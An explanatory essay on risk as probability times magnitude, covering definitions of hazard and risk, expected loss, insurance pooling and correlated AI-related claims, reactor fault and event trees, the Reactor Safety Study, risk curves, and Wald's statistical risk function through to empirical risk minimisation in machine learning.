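# Risk as probability times magnitude in AI safety's conception of harm

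## What risk, hazard, harm and expected loss mean

In AI safety, as in most of engineering, risk measures possible harm by how likely it is and how bad it would be. Researchers in AI safety, the study of how artificial intelligence systems might do damage and how people can prevent it, took this measure from older fields, chiefly insurance, reactor engineering and statistics. They also took the habit of multiplying likelihood by severity to get a single number, the expected loss. For example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of 5,000 deaths is an expected loss of 5 deaths.

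Multiplying probability by magnitude is easier than agreeing on what "risk" means. When the Society for Risk Analysis, the field's professional body, was new, it set up a committee to define the word. After four years the committee gave up and advised each author to choose a definition and explain it clearly (Kaplan, 1997, *The Words of Risk Analysis*).

### Hazard, harm and risk

A hazard is a source of possible harm, whether or not harm follows. Harm is the damage that a person, or anything else that can be made worse off, actually suffers. Risk concerns how likely a hazard is to cause harm and how much harm it would cause.

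Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, use the ocean to explain the difference between hazard and risk. The ocean is a hazard, and crossing it is a great risk in a rowboat but a small one on the liner Queen Elizabeth. They write this as risk = hazard / safeguards. The equation can't be given units, but it shows that more safeguards reduce a risk without ever bringing it to zero. Knowledge is also a safeguard, since a driver who knows about a hole around the corner is in less danger from it than one who doesn't.

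Engineers who write product standards divide the chain from hazard to harm into more steps. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), or Guide 51, is the two international standards bodies' guidance for the committees that draft such standards. It distinguishes a hazardous situation, in which people, property or the environment are exposed to a hazard, from a hazardous event, which can cause harm. A gas cylinder in a kitchen is a hazard, a family cooking beside it is in a hazardous situation, the valve starting to leak is a hazardous event, and burns are the harm.

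Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, complained that writers on AI often used "hazard", "risk" and "threat" interchangeably, although "threat" comes from computer security, where it refers to an event that could compromise a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. In Khlaaf's example, the hazard is a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce text) whose output carries bias that harms some groups more than others. Khlaaf rates the severity of the risk as "critical", because the output might contribute to incitement or discrimination that injures several people, and its likelihood as "occasional", which means between one in a thousand and one in ten.

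The distinction matters in practice for AI because developers mostly measure hazard. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, point out that most public attempts to estimate AI risk stop at testing what a model can do, and that capabilities are sources of risk, not risks themselves. If a test shows that a model can talk a novice through making a toxin, an analyst estimating the risk would also need to know how many people would try, how many of them would succeed and how many victims there would be. Even specialists can blur the distinction. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), which argues that AI developers should learn more from safety engineering, lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities as a "hazardous event". A capability that nobody has used is not yet an event, so "hazard"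 seems the better word.

### Five meanings of "risk"

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson sorted the technical uses of the word into five. The examples are all about smoking, and all come from Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*:

1. An unwanted event that may or may not occur. Lung cancer is one of the major risks that affect smokers.
2. The cause of such an event. Smoking is by far the most important health risk in industrialised countries.
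3. The probability of such an event. The risk that smoking will shorten a smoker's life may be as high as 50%.
4. The statistical expectation value of such events, meaning probability multiplied by severity. The total risk from smoking is higher than that from any other cause that risk analysts have examined.
5. The fact that someone decides with known probabilities. Researchers know the odds of smoking-related diseases so well that the choice to smoke counts as a "decision under risk".

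The second meaning is what safety engineers call a hazard. The fifth comes from decision theory, where a decision is made under "risk" if the probabilities are known and under "uncertainty" if they are unknown or known only roughly. Hansson thinks that clear cases of decision under risk hardly exist outside textbooks about dice and coins. If the term were used strictly in this sense, most choices about new technology would involve uncertainty rather than risk.

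Engineers usually use the third meaning, probability, or the fourth, expectation value, which is the standard one in professional risk analysis. The two are easy to confuse. If half of a country's smokers quit, the risk from smoking, measured in expected deaths, would fall a great deal, but each remaining smoker would still have the same 50% probability of a shortened life.

### Expected loss

It is not hard to see why analysts want both ingredients. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, part of an engineering textbook, compares a 50% chance of losing €100 with a 50% chance of losing €1,000. Someone who looked only at the probabilities would call these the same risk. Someone who looked only at the sums would miss the difference between a 50% and a 1% chance of losing the €1,000. Multiplying takes account of both. Where several things could go wrong, the analyst lists them so that no two overlap,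 multiplies each one's probability (p) by its severity (s), and adds up:

expected loss = p₁ × s₁ + p₂ × s₂ + … + pₙ × sₙ

On a hypothetical ferry line, nobody dies in 90% of years, a minor accident kills 2 people in 9%, and a sinking kills 50 in 1%. The expected loss is 0.90 × 0 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.01 × 50 = 0.68 deaths a year. "Expected" here means the average over a very long run of such years, not the most likely outcome for next year, which is zero deaths.

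The unit depends on how the analyst measures severity. Deaths are a common choice for accidents, but the unit could also be euros a year. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), people have calculated expectation values since the 17th century but only began calling them "risk" in 1975, with a study of nuclear reactors, and some risk analysts now regard this as the only correct use of the word.

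The sum doesn't show whether the deaths come from many small accidents or a few terrible ones. On the ferries, the rare sinking accounts for 0.50 of the 0.68 expected deaths a year, but a reader who sees only the total cannot tell. TU Delft's textbook makes the same point. For this reason, Kaplan and Garrick prefer to say "probability and consequence" rather than "probability times consequence", and to keep the whole list.

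Guide 51 defines risk as a "combination" of the probability that harm will occur and the severity of that harm. An analyst may therefore multiply the two, look up the pair in a table, or report both. The guide is more specific about the probability, which depends on exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. If a pipe has a 1 in 100 chance of leaking in a given year, a worker is in the room a quarter of the time, and half of those present would fail to get out, then that worker's yearly probability of harm is 0.01 × 0.25 × 0.5, or 1 in 800.

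This definition is now used well beyond product standards. Electropedia's *risk* (2013), an entry in the electrical standards body's online dictionary, repeats it word for word and notes that the French "risque" can also mean the hazard. The European Union's AI Act uses it almost unchanged, as *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) notes, and applies it to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. ISO also has a competing definition in ISO 31000, which defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, so an unexpected benefit also counts as a risk. Touzet and colleagues don't use that definition because it is about managing an organisation, whereas the risks of advanced AI affect people well beyond the developer.

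Some developers multiply factors to score risk, but the product is not always an expected loss. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's rule that risk equals likelihood times severity times observability, which gives each hazard a score from 1 to 64. In the fuller version of the rule, duration and speed of onset appear to stand in for severity. A hazard that is hard to detect scores higher than an equally likely and equally damaging one that is easy to detect. The scores rank hazards by how much they worry the people who must manage them, but they can't be converted into numbers of deaths or euros.

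### Frequency and degree of belief

The p in the formula can be a frequency or a degree of belief. A frequency is how often an outcome occurs in repeated trials, or would occur if someone ran them. A degree of belief is how confident a person is that something will happen, given what they know.

Kaplan and Garrick keep the word "probability" for degrees of belief and use a lottery to give the numbers a meaning. A probability of 0.632 is the confidence a person should have that a coupon drawn blindfolded from a well-mixed basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000 will be number 632 or lower. If a friend gives a horse a probability of 0.632 of winning tomorrow, the listener knows exactly how confident the friend is, even though the race will be run only once. Kaplan later used frequencies for situations that repeat and degrees of belief for one-off ventures such as a mission to Mars. For situations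 that could repeat but have not yet done so, the analyst states a degree of belief about what the frequency would be. For example, a machine part with a long record of use has a known failure rate, but for a new type of part there are only experts' estimates.

This reflects a disagreement about whether risk depends on the world or on what the observer knows. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a person who does not know whether the grass snake is poisonous is uncertain but runs no risk of poisoning, because the snake has no poison. In Kaplan and Garrick's example, somebody put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. The man would have said that reaching into it was no risk, and anyone who knew about the snake would have called it very risky. They conclude that risk is relative to the observer, and that "absolute" risk always turns out to be somebody else's perceived risk. The example does not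 quite prove this, because in ordinary speech most people would say that there was a risk all along and the man was wrong about it. But their point is stronger for events that have never happened, because no one has comparable knowledge against which to check a risk estimate.

Kaplan thought that evidence, not mood, fixes the right degree of belief, so two people with the same evidence should arrive at the same probability. Hansson is warier of such numbers because experts can be wrong, and for an outsider that possibility may be a large part of the danger.

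### Two systems with the same expected loss

Imagine two AI systems, each with 10 million users. System A kills 10 of its users every year. System B has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of killing one million of its users, and otherwise kills nobody.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of any deaths in a given year | certain | 1 in 100,000 |
| Deaths if there are any | 10 | 1,000,000 |
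| Expected loss per year | 10 deaths | 10 deaths |
| Each user's yearly risk of death | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |

For B, the figure in the last row is the chance of the disaster (1 in 100,000) times the share of users it would kill (1 in 10), which gives each user a 1 in a million chance of dying.

Under other definitions of risk, A and B are not equally risky. If risk is the probability that the system kills anyone this year, A is 100,000 times riskier than B. TU Delft's textbook reproduces a list of eleven formal definitions from the social sciences. One of them defines risk as the seriousness of the worst possible consequence, which makes B 100,000 times riskier than A.

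There is a good case that systems A and B are equally dangerous. A person choosing between them has the same chance of dying either way, and anyone who thinks B is worse has to explain which of B's users is worse off than a user of A. Kaplan and Garrick would say that a rare disaster and a steady series of deaths clearly differ. That seems right, but two risks can differ without one being more dangerous, and their objection doesn't show which is worse.

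The evidence for the two figures of ten expected deaths a year also differs. Anyone can check A's figure by counting the dead each year. Over fifty years A will have killed 500 people, while B, if each year's chance is independent, will most likely (about 99.95%) have killed nobody. Even if B's true yearly chance were ten times higher, fifty years without a death would still be very likely, so the record would be unlikely to reveal the mistake. Whether A and B are equally dangerous remains an open question, and two people could disagree about it even if they accepted every number in the table.

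In AI safety, "risk" mostly has the Guide 51 meaning, with likelihood and severity as separate quantities. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm, and a hazard as any event or activity that could cause harm. Its glossary has no entry for "harm". The report describes loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible, as a risk of "uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity". Some of the experts it cites find human extinction by this route plausible, and others think such outcomes implausible. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) also describes loss of control as very severe if it happens, with a likelihood that is very hard to estimate. An analyst calculating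 the expected loss would therefore have a large severity but no agreed probability to multiply it by.

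## Expected loss in insurance and reactor safety

Insurers and reactor engineers both calculate expected losses, but they estimate probabilities differently. Insurers can usually work from a long record of claims. Serious reactor accidents are too rare for that, so engineers estimate the chance of one from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts.

### The pure premium

Suppose an insurance policy covers a 1% yearly chance of a €100,000 loss. The expected loss is 0.01 × €100,000 = €1,000 a year, which actuaries call the pure premium. Customers pay more than that because the insurer adds a "loading" for its costs, its profit and a margin for bad years.

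On average, people who buy insurance lose money. Rubin made this point in *Probability Times Consequence* (1986), at a conference where most of the delegates came from the nuclear industry. In Rubin's example, a parent has a 1 in 100 chance of dying this year, and the death would leave the family $50,000 short. The expected loss is $500, and a policy will surely cost more than that. Yet scientists who call the public irrational about risk buy such policies themselves, because their families couldn't cope with the loss.

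The insurer can cope because it averages over many families. With 10,000 policies it expects 100 claims a year, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 10. In roughly 95 years out of 100 there will be between 80 and 120 claims, so the cost per policy will be between €800 and €1,200. With only 100 policies the insurer would expect one claim, give or take one, and four claims in a bad year would cost €4,000 per policy. With a million policies, the cost per policy would be within 2% of €1,000 in roughly 95 years out of 100. Pooling works because income grows in proportion to the number of policies, while the typical error in total claims grows only with its square root.

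### Claims that arrive together

All of this depends on the losses being independent. Suppose instead that they are perfectly correlated, so that in any given year either every customer has a loss or none does.

| 10,000 policies | Independent losses | Perfectly correlated losses |
|---|---|---|
| Pure premium | €1,000 | €1,000 |
| Expected claims per year | 100 | 100 |
| Typical year | 80 to 120 claims | no claims |
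| Worst 1% of years | about 124 claims or more | 10,000 claims |
| Cost of such a year | about €12 million or more | €1 billion |

The pure premium is the same in both columns, but in the second it is nearly useless for judging whether the insurer can pay. Pure premiums total €10 million a year. The one bad year could be the first, and it would take 100 years of pure premiums to pay for it.

Even a correlation of 0.01 between every pair of policies, on a scale where 0 means no link and 1 means that they always produce claims together, raises the standard deviation from 10 claims to 100. Selling more policies then does little to reduce the uncertainty relative to the expected number of claims. With a million policies, the insurer expects 10,000 claims, and the standard deviation is almost 10,000.

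### How an insurer goes bankrupt

Actuaries usually model the number of claims and the size of each claim separately. If N is the number of claims in a year and Z₁, Z₂ and so on are their sizes, the year's total is

X = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N

If claim sizes don't depend on the number of claims, the average total loss is the average number of claims times the average claim size. This is the expected loss formula with a frequency in place of a probability.

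The average doesn't tell the insurer how much money to keep in reserve. Ruin theory, which the Swedish actuary Filip Lundberg founded in 1903, deals with this. The insurer starts with some capital, collects premiums steadily and pays claims as they come, and it is ruined if the balance ever falls below zero. An insurer that charges exactly the pure premium will be ruined sooner or later, however much capital it starts with, because a long enough run of bad luck is certain to come. With a loading it has a chance of surviving for ever. If claims arrive independently at a steady average rate, and most are small while a few are large (an exponential distribution), the formula is

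chance of ruin = 1/(1 + θ) × e^(−θu / ((1 + θ)μ))

where θ is the loading as a share of the pure premium, u is the starting capital and μ is the average claim. With a 10% loading and an average claim of €100,000, an insurer that starts with €1 million has a 37% chance of eventual ruin. One that starts with €5 million has a 1% chance. Both expect the same profit from the same policies.

If the losses are perfectly correlated, neither €5 million nor €500 million provides any protection. Insurers therefore look at their worst years as well as the average. One measure they use is conditional value at risk, the average loss in a specified share of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 1%.

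Rubin applied similar reasoning to survival. A starving tribe of 50 expects two members to die overnight. It finds a field of mushrooms with a 1 in 50 chance of being poisonous, in which case everyone who eats them dies. If the whole tribe eats, the expected loss is one death, so eating is the better choice under the formula. A tribe that took this bet in 50 famines would have a 64% chance of wiping itself out. Rubin thinks this shows that multiplying probability by magnitude is irrational when the group's survival is at stake. The argument works only if the tribe can replace the two people it loses each time it refuses. If it can't, repeated refusals would also wipe it out, though more slowly.

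### Insuring AI

If ten thousand firms use the same AI model to answer their customers, their risks are not independent, because a flaw in the model exposes all of them. The law firm Fasken's *Insurers could pull back from AI coverage* (2025) describes insurers' worry that the failure of a single AI model could cause losses for thousands of policyholders at once, a situation the usual actuarial models are not designed for.

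Property insurers sell policies in many regions because one storm can damage many houses at once. According to Insurance Business' *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re sees less scope for this with AI because failures can spread through shared models regardless of geography. Lockton Re and Armilla made the same point in a report covered by Asia Insurance Review, and added that spreading policies across industries doesn't solve the problem either. Rosanes (2026) reported in *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent* that research by the insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen found that losses can be correlated even with several AI providers.

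Most of these warnings come from firms that sell or arrange cover, which have a commercial reason to stress the danger. The best-known loss is also only an approximate example. Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* mentions an outage at a major technology provider in November 2025 that cost an estimated $5 billion to $15 billion. The outage shows what happens when many businesses depend on one supplier, but not what happens when a widely used model gives many of them the same bad answer. Firms also use models for different purposes and check the output in different ways, so a flaw would rarely hurt all of them. But by the arithmetic above, even a correlation of 0.01 is enough to undo most of the benefit of pooling.

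On 23 November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from corporate policies. WR Berkley's exclusion would apply to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Uneasy About Covering Corporate AI Risks*. AIG told Illinois regulators that generative AI is a wide-ranging technology and that claims over it will probably increase, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. Insurers can usually deal with more claims by charging more. Still, the exclusions do not prove that insurers fear one enormous loss, because they may have too little data to set a price.

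By mid-2026 insurers had standard wording for excluding AI risks, supplied by the Insurance Services Office. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three of its clauses that insurers can add to a general liability policy. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that in August there were 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force, and that no state-licensed ("admitted") insurer offered a product to replace the lost cover.

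Insurers still cover some AI losses. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products, endorsements and exclusion regimes. Insurers explicitly cover some of the losses and exclude others. A third group is "silent", which means that an older policy, written for cyberattacks or professional mistakes, might turn out to cover a loss nobody considered when writing it. Swift (2026), in *Large losses likely before AI becomes stand-alone insurance class*, expects existing products to absorb the first few large losses. In that case some insurers will pay for risks they never priced into their premiums.

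### Pricing disasters that have not happened

An actuary could still use the claim-number and claim-size model for AI by treating a shared flaw as one event with a very large loss. But the average number and size of claims are hard to estimate when there are no past events. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one group invent detailed disaster scenarios and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate how often each would happen and what it would cost.

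Carpenter and colleagues took the idea from the US Treasury, which asks insurers to estimate their losses from invented terrorist attacks. In one scenario, a car bomb with 100 pounds of TNT scatters radioactive caesium over Atlanta, and the instructions specify the street corner, time, wind speed and affected neighbourhoods. In Carpenter and colleagues' AI version, a terrorist gets a recipe for a cheap nerve agent from an AI system, makes it in a borrowed laboratory and leaves traces in twenty New York subway cars, in which 5,000 people travel before the authorities close the subway. They would repeat the exercise with new scenarios to move events from the unimagined category to the imagined one. A third category contains events that have already happened.

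The gain is easy to calculate in their model. Suppose the underwriters think an imagined disaster would happen once in 1,000 years and cost $10 billion. The disaster adds $10 million a year to the expected loss. An analyst who looks only at past events and had a 20% chance of thinking of the disaster anyway would miss $8 million of that amount on average.

This treats the underwriters' estimate as correct. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that there is nothing to check an estimate against when the disaster hasn't happened. They allow for random errors, but the errors in their main calculation average out to zero, while real ones might all be in the same direction. The Treasury's exercise is also mostly about the size of the losses, and for AI the frequency is probably harder to estimate.

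Because a vivid story might lead people to overestimate the danger, Carpenter and colleagues want to keep the writers of such stories apart from the underwriters, who can then give a frightening story a very low frequency. Their argument assumes that underwriters estimate frequency more accurately for larger disasters. One might expect the opposite, since underwriters have most experience with ordinary losses.

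Insurers had excluded a new technology before. Rubin told the 1986 conference that home insurance policies did not cover damage from a nuclear accident, and that the United States and Canada had passed special laws to limit reactor operators' liability. According to Rubin, insurers raise their prices roughly in proportion to the possible loss until it is more than the company could bear, and then refuse to cover it. Governments and engineers therefore had to estimate how likely a reactor accident was without any insurance claims data.

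### Fault trees and event trees

Engineers solved part of this problem by breaking an accident down into smaller failures that do have a record. They use two kinds of diagram. A fault tree works backwards from a failure to its causes, and an event tree works forwards from an initial fault to its possible outcomes. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes both in a review of methods that might suit AI.

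In a hypothetical reactor, the emergency cooling system has two pumps, either of which is enough, and one power supply that serves both. An engineer puts "emergency cooling fails" at the top of the fault tree. This happens if the power supply fails or if both pumps fail. The power supply fails 1 time in 1,000 and each pump fails 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, the probability that both pumps fail is the product of their probabilities, or 1 in 10,000. For small probabilities, the chance that at least one of two events happens is approximately their sum, so the cooling system fails about 0.0001 + 0.001 = 0.0011 of the time. The power supply accounts for ten elevenths of that, so adding a second power supply would improve safety much more than adding a third pump.

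The event tree begins with a broken pipe, which happens in this reactor once in 1,000 years. If the cooling also fails, the core melts, and the outcome then depends on whether the containment building holds, which it does 9 times out of 10.

| After the pipe breaks | Frequency | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling works | about 1 in 1,000 years | 0 |
| Cooling fails, containment holds | about 1 in 1 million years | 2 |
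| Cooling fails, containment fails | about 1 in 9 million years | 5,000 |

The engineer now has an estimated frequency for a disaster that has never happened. The expected loss is about 0.00055 deaths a year, nearly all of it from the last row.

The weak point in this calculation, as in the insurer's, is the assumption that failures are independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of three safety valves in one factory hall, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. The chance that all three fail is higher than one in a billion, because a single fire or maintenance mistake could damage them all. In the invented reactor, a maintenance mistake that disables both pumps 1 time in 1,000 would almost double the cooling system's failure rate. An AI developer who uses one copy of a model to check another's work could have the same problem, since both copies may miss the same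 mistake.

Jackson and colleagues think the method fits AI poorly for a more basic reason. It assumes that engineers can list most of the ways a system might fail in advance. A language model works in open-ended situations, and its mistakes can look like correct answers. They describe an adaptation for AI that puts each risk into a band instead of giving it an exact probability, and records the assumptions behind that choice.

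### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1967 F. R. Farmer, a safety specialist at the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority, proposed judging reactors by a range of accidents instead of a single worst one. He graphed the frequency of radioactive releases against their size and drew a sloping line, an early numerical safety limit, to separate tolerable accidents from intolerable ones. If expected loss were all that mattered, a release ten times larger would have to be ten times rarer. Farmer's line required it to be about 30 times rarer.

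In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, or WASH-1400, led by the MIT nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen. According to Jackson and colleagues, it was the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the probability of a catastrophe in a complex system. The study also gave "risk" the meaning of expected loss in risk analysis. Rasmussen's team estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation, and that most meltdowns would kill few people or none. They plotted curves for reactors, air crashes and dam failures on the same axes, and the reactors' curve was far below the others.

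In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis reported to the Commission. The group approved of the trees as a method but could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low. It was sure that the study had greatly understated their uncertainty. The Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979, and two months later part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. American power reactors had by then run for a few hundred reactor-years, and Rasmussen's figure implies a chance of about 2% that a core would melt in that time. A single accident, at a type of plant the team had not analysed, doesn't refute the figure, but it does make the reviewers' complaint look reasonable.

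### The curve instead of the average

Kaplan and Garrick published their definition of risk in 1981, partly in response to this dispute. They thought a risk analysis should answer three questions. What can go wrong? How likely is it? If it happens, what are the consequences? Each answer is a "triplet" (s, p, x) of a scenario, its probability and its damage, and the risk is the whole set:

R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …}

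The ferry line from the previous section has three triplets: a year without deaths (probability 0.90), a minor accident with 2 deaths (0.09) and a sinking with 50 deaths (0.01). To draw its risk curve, the analyst orders the scenarios by damage and adds up their probabilities, starting with the most damaging. The chance of at least 50 deaths is 0.01, and the chance of at least 2 deaths is 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. The plot looks like a staircase and approaches a smooth curve as more scenarios are added.

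These are the curves for Systems A and B, which both have an expected loss of 10 deaths a year. Each step along either axis is a factor of ten.

```
Chance per year of at least this many deaths

certain       AAAAAAA
                    A
1 in 10             A
                    A
1 in 100            A
                    A
1 in 1,000          A
                    A
1 in 10,000         A
                    A
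1 in 100,000  BBBBBBABBBBBBBBBBBBBBBBBBBBBBBBBBBBBB
                    A                             B
              +-----+-----+-----+-----+-----+-----+
              1     10    100   1k    10k   100k  1m
                             deaths
```

Each curve shows the chance of at least a given number of deaths. A's curve is high and stops at 10 deaths, while B's is very low and extends to a million. The expected loss is the sum of the chances of at least one death, at least two deaths and so on, which is 10 × 1 = 10 for A and 1,000,000 × 0.00001 = 10 for B. On linear axes, this sum is the area under the curve, so curves with very different shapes can have the same expected loss.

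Kaplan and Garrick therefore treat the whole curve as the risk, because multiplying probability by magnitude keeps only the area under the curve and loses its shape. They also point out that when two curves cross, as those of A and B do at 10 deaths, neither risk is simply bigger than the other. An analyst can still rank them by giving every size of loss a weight and averaging, but Kaplan and Garrick warn that this loses a great deal of information. They would prefer to show a decision-maker both curves and the extra cost of one design, and ask whether that cost is worth paying.

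This advice is sensible, but it leaves the hardest step to the decision-maker. Anyone who chooses between A and B has in effect decided how much worse a million deaths at once are than ten deaths a year for 100,000 years, even if they never write that weight down. A formula at least makes the weight explicit. The strongest reason for keeping the curve is that people who disagree about the weights can still use the same analysis.

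When there is more than one kind of damage, Kaplan and Garrick replace the curve with a surface, which gives the probability of exceeding, say, both a number of deaths and an amount of lost property. One of their tables, for a 1,000-mile train journey with spent nuclear fuel, gives the probability that at least a certain number of people receive at least a certain dose of radiation. The chance that anyone receives at least one millirem, a very small dose, is about 1 in 85,000.

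They dealt with the Lewis group's complaint by drawing a family of curves to show the analyst's uncertainty about how often an accident would happen. For example, one curve shows a frequency that the analyst is 90% confident the accident will not exceed, and another shows the 50% level. This uncertainty can change the expected loss as well as the confidence people should have in it. Suppose experts on System B think yearly chances of 1 in a million, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 are equally plausible. The middle estimate still gives 10 deaths a year, but the average of the three gives 37, because the highest estimate raises the average far more than the lowest one reduces it. An analyst who understates the uncertainty by reporting only the middle estimate may therefore understate the expected loss too.

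### Scenarios that nobody has thought of

Critics of the Reactor Safety Study also objected that the list of possible accidents is endless, so any analysis must leave some out, and the accident that happens may be one of them. Kaplan and Garrick took this objection seriously.

Their first reply was that incompleteness can't be a reason to reject reactors in particular, since an analysis of the alternatives would be incomplete too. That is true, but the gaps need not be equally large. People have burned coal for centuries, long enough to discover most of what can go wrong. A new type of reactor, or a new kind of AI system, probably has more problems that no one has discovered yet.

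Their second reply was to add a scenario called "other" to the list, covering everything the analyst has not thought of, and to give it a probability like the rest. The analyst always knows that no such scenario has happened yet, because otherwise it would already be on the list. The analyst can then use Bayes' theorem to revise the probability in light of that evidence.

Suppose that plants of one type have run for a combined 1,000 years without an unforeseen accident. If such accidents happened once in 100 years, the chance of this record would be about 1 in 23,000, so an analyst can practically rule out that rate. If they happened once in 10,000 years, the chance would be 90%, and at once in a million years it would be 99.9%. The record hardly helps to distinguish the last two rates, although one is 100 times the other, so the choice between them depends mostly on what the analyst believed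 beforehand.

The "other" scenario also needs an estimate of its damage, which a clean record can't provide. If its probability is put at 1 in 10,000 a year, the expected loss is 0.01 deaths a year if it would kill 100 people and 100 deaths a year if it would kill a million. Carpenter and colleagues leave such events out of their estimate and try to leave out fewer by inventing more stories. For AI the clean record is also short, and developers keep replacing their models with more capable ones, so a year without surprises from one model is only weak evidence about the next.

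## Expected loss in statistics and machine learning

Statisticians were using "risk" to mean expected loss decades before the Reactor Safety Study. The mathematician Abraham Wald began building a theory of decisions around it in 1939, and machine learning researchers later adopted both the word and the formula. Most modern AI systems have therefore learned by reducing something their developers call risk, which is usually a measure of wrong predictions rather than harm.

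### Wald's risk function

During the Second World War, Wald worked in the United States on methods for inspecting mass-produced goods. Schneeweiss (2005), in *Abraham Wald*, gives the example of ammunition, which an inspector can test only by destroying it. Suppose an inspector has to accept or reject a batch of shells and may fire one of them first. In a good batch, 10% of the shells are duds, and in a bad batch, 50% are.

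In Wald's theory, the good batch and the bad batch are the possible states of the world, and accepting and rejecting are the possible decisions. A loss function gives the cost of each decision in each state. Here, accepting a bad batch costs $100,000, rejecting a good one costs $20,000, and a correct decision costs nothing. A decision rule fixes in advance what the inspector will do after each possible test result. The risk function is the rule's expected loss in each state:

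r(θ, δ) = average of W(θ, δ(x)) over the results x that could occur in state θ

where θ is the state, δ is the decision rule, δ(x) is the decision it gives after result x, and W is the loss.

| Decision rule | Risk if the batch is good | Risk if the batch is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Accept without testing | $0 | $100,000 |
| Reject without testing | $20,000 | $0 |
| Accept only if the shell fires | $2,000 | $50,000 |
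| Accept only if the shell fails | $18,000 | $50,000 |

An inspector who accepts only if the shell fires will reject a good batch 10% of the time, at an average cost of 0.1 × $20,000 = $2,000, and accept a bad batch half the time, at an average cost of 0.5 × $100,000 = $50,000. Accepting only if the shell fails is never better than this rule and is sometimes worse, so Wald would discard it as "inadmissible". None of the other three rules is best for both good and bad batches.

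One way to choose between them is to give each state a probability and pick the rule with the lowest average risk, which statisticians call the Bayes rule. If 10% of batches are bad, going by the test shell costs 0.9 × $2,000 + 0.1 × $50,000 = $6,800 on average, compared with $10,000 for accepting untested and $18,000 for rejecting untested. If only 1% of batches are bad, accepting untested is cheapest.

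For people who don't know the probabilities, Wald suggested the minimax rule, the one whose largest risk is smallest. Among the rules in the table, that is rejecting without testing, which never costs more than $20,000. The inspector can lower that maximum by choosing between two rules at random. Rejecting outright 12 times in 17, and going by the test shell the other 5 times, has a risk of about $14,700 whether the batch is good or bad.

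That mixed rule is also a Bayes rule for an inspector who thinks there is a 26% chance of a bad batch. As Schneeweiss explains, Wald showed that under certain conditions a minimax rule is the Bayes rule for the least favourable set of probabilities. Someone who plans for the worst without stating any probabilities then acts as if they had stated some.

Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, discusses the statistician Leonard Savage's 1951 objection that the minimax rule is "ultrapessimistic" because it can lead people to ignore evidence. Suppose an old drug cures half of patients and nobody knows anything about a new one. Any rule that lets a trial decide will sometimes choose the new drug when it is worse, so the rule with the best worst case is to prescribe the old drug whatever the trial finds. Manski prefers to minimise the largest regret, the shortfall from the best decision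 in each state. By that standard, always prescribing the old drug is a poor rule, because the new one might cure everybody. The inspector's losses are already shortfalls from the correct decision, so both rules give the same answer about the shells.

With two options, regret is the probability of choosing the worse one times the magnitude of the resulting loss. A conventional significance test limits the probability of one kind of mistake, usually to 5%, regardless of how large the loss would be. Manski reports that, in a trial with 145 patients on each of two treatments, a doctor who chose the treatment with more successes would lose at most about 1 percentage point of success on average, while one who relied on the usual test could lose 5.

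### Training as risk minimisation

*Patterns, predictions, and actions*, a machine learning textbook, traces the field back through decision theory and statistics to 18th-century life insurers, who predicted deaths from past records without knowing what caused them. Wald treated a statistical test as a choice between two actions. *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory* (2024) notes that machine learning researchers now call this problem binary classification, as in deciding whether a photograph shows a tumour.

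The usual mathematical form of learning is the one that Vapnik set out in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*. A model f receives an input x, such as a photograph, and gives an answer f(x). A loss function L measures the discrepancy between that answer and the correct one, y. The true risk is the average loss over all the cases the model could meet, weighted by how often they occur. Nobody knows this average, so developers replace it with the empirical risk, which is the average over a sample of m examples:

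empirical risk = (1/m) × [L(y₁, f(x₁)) + L(y₂, f(x₂)) + … + L(yₘ, f(xₘ))]

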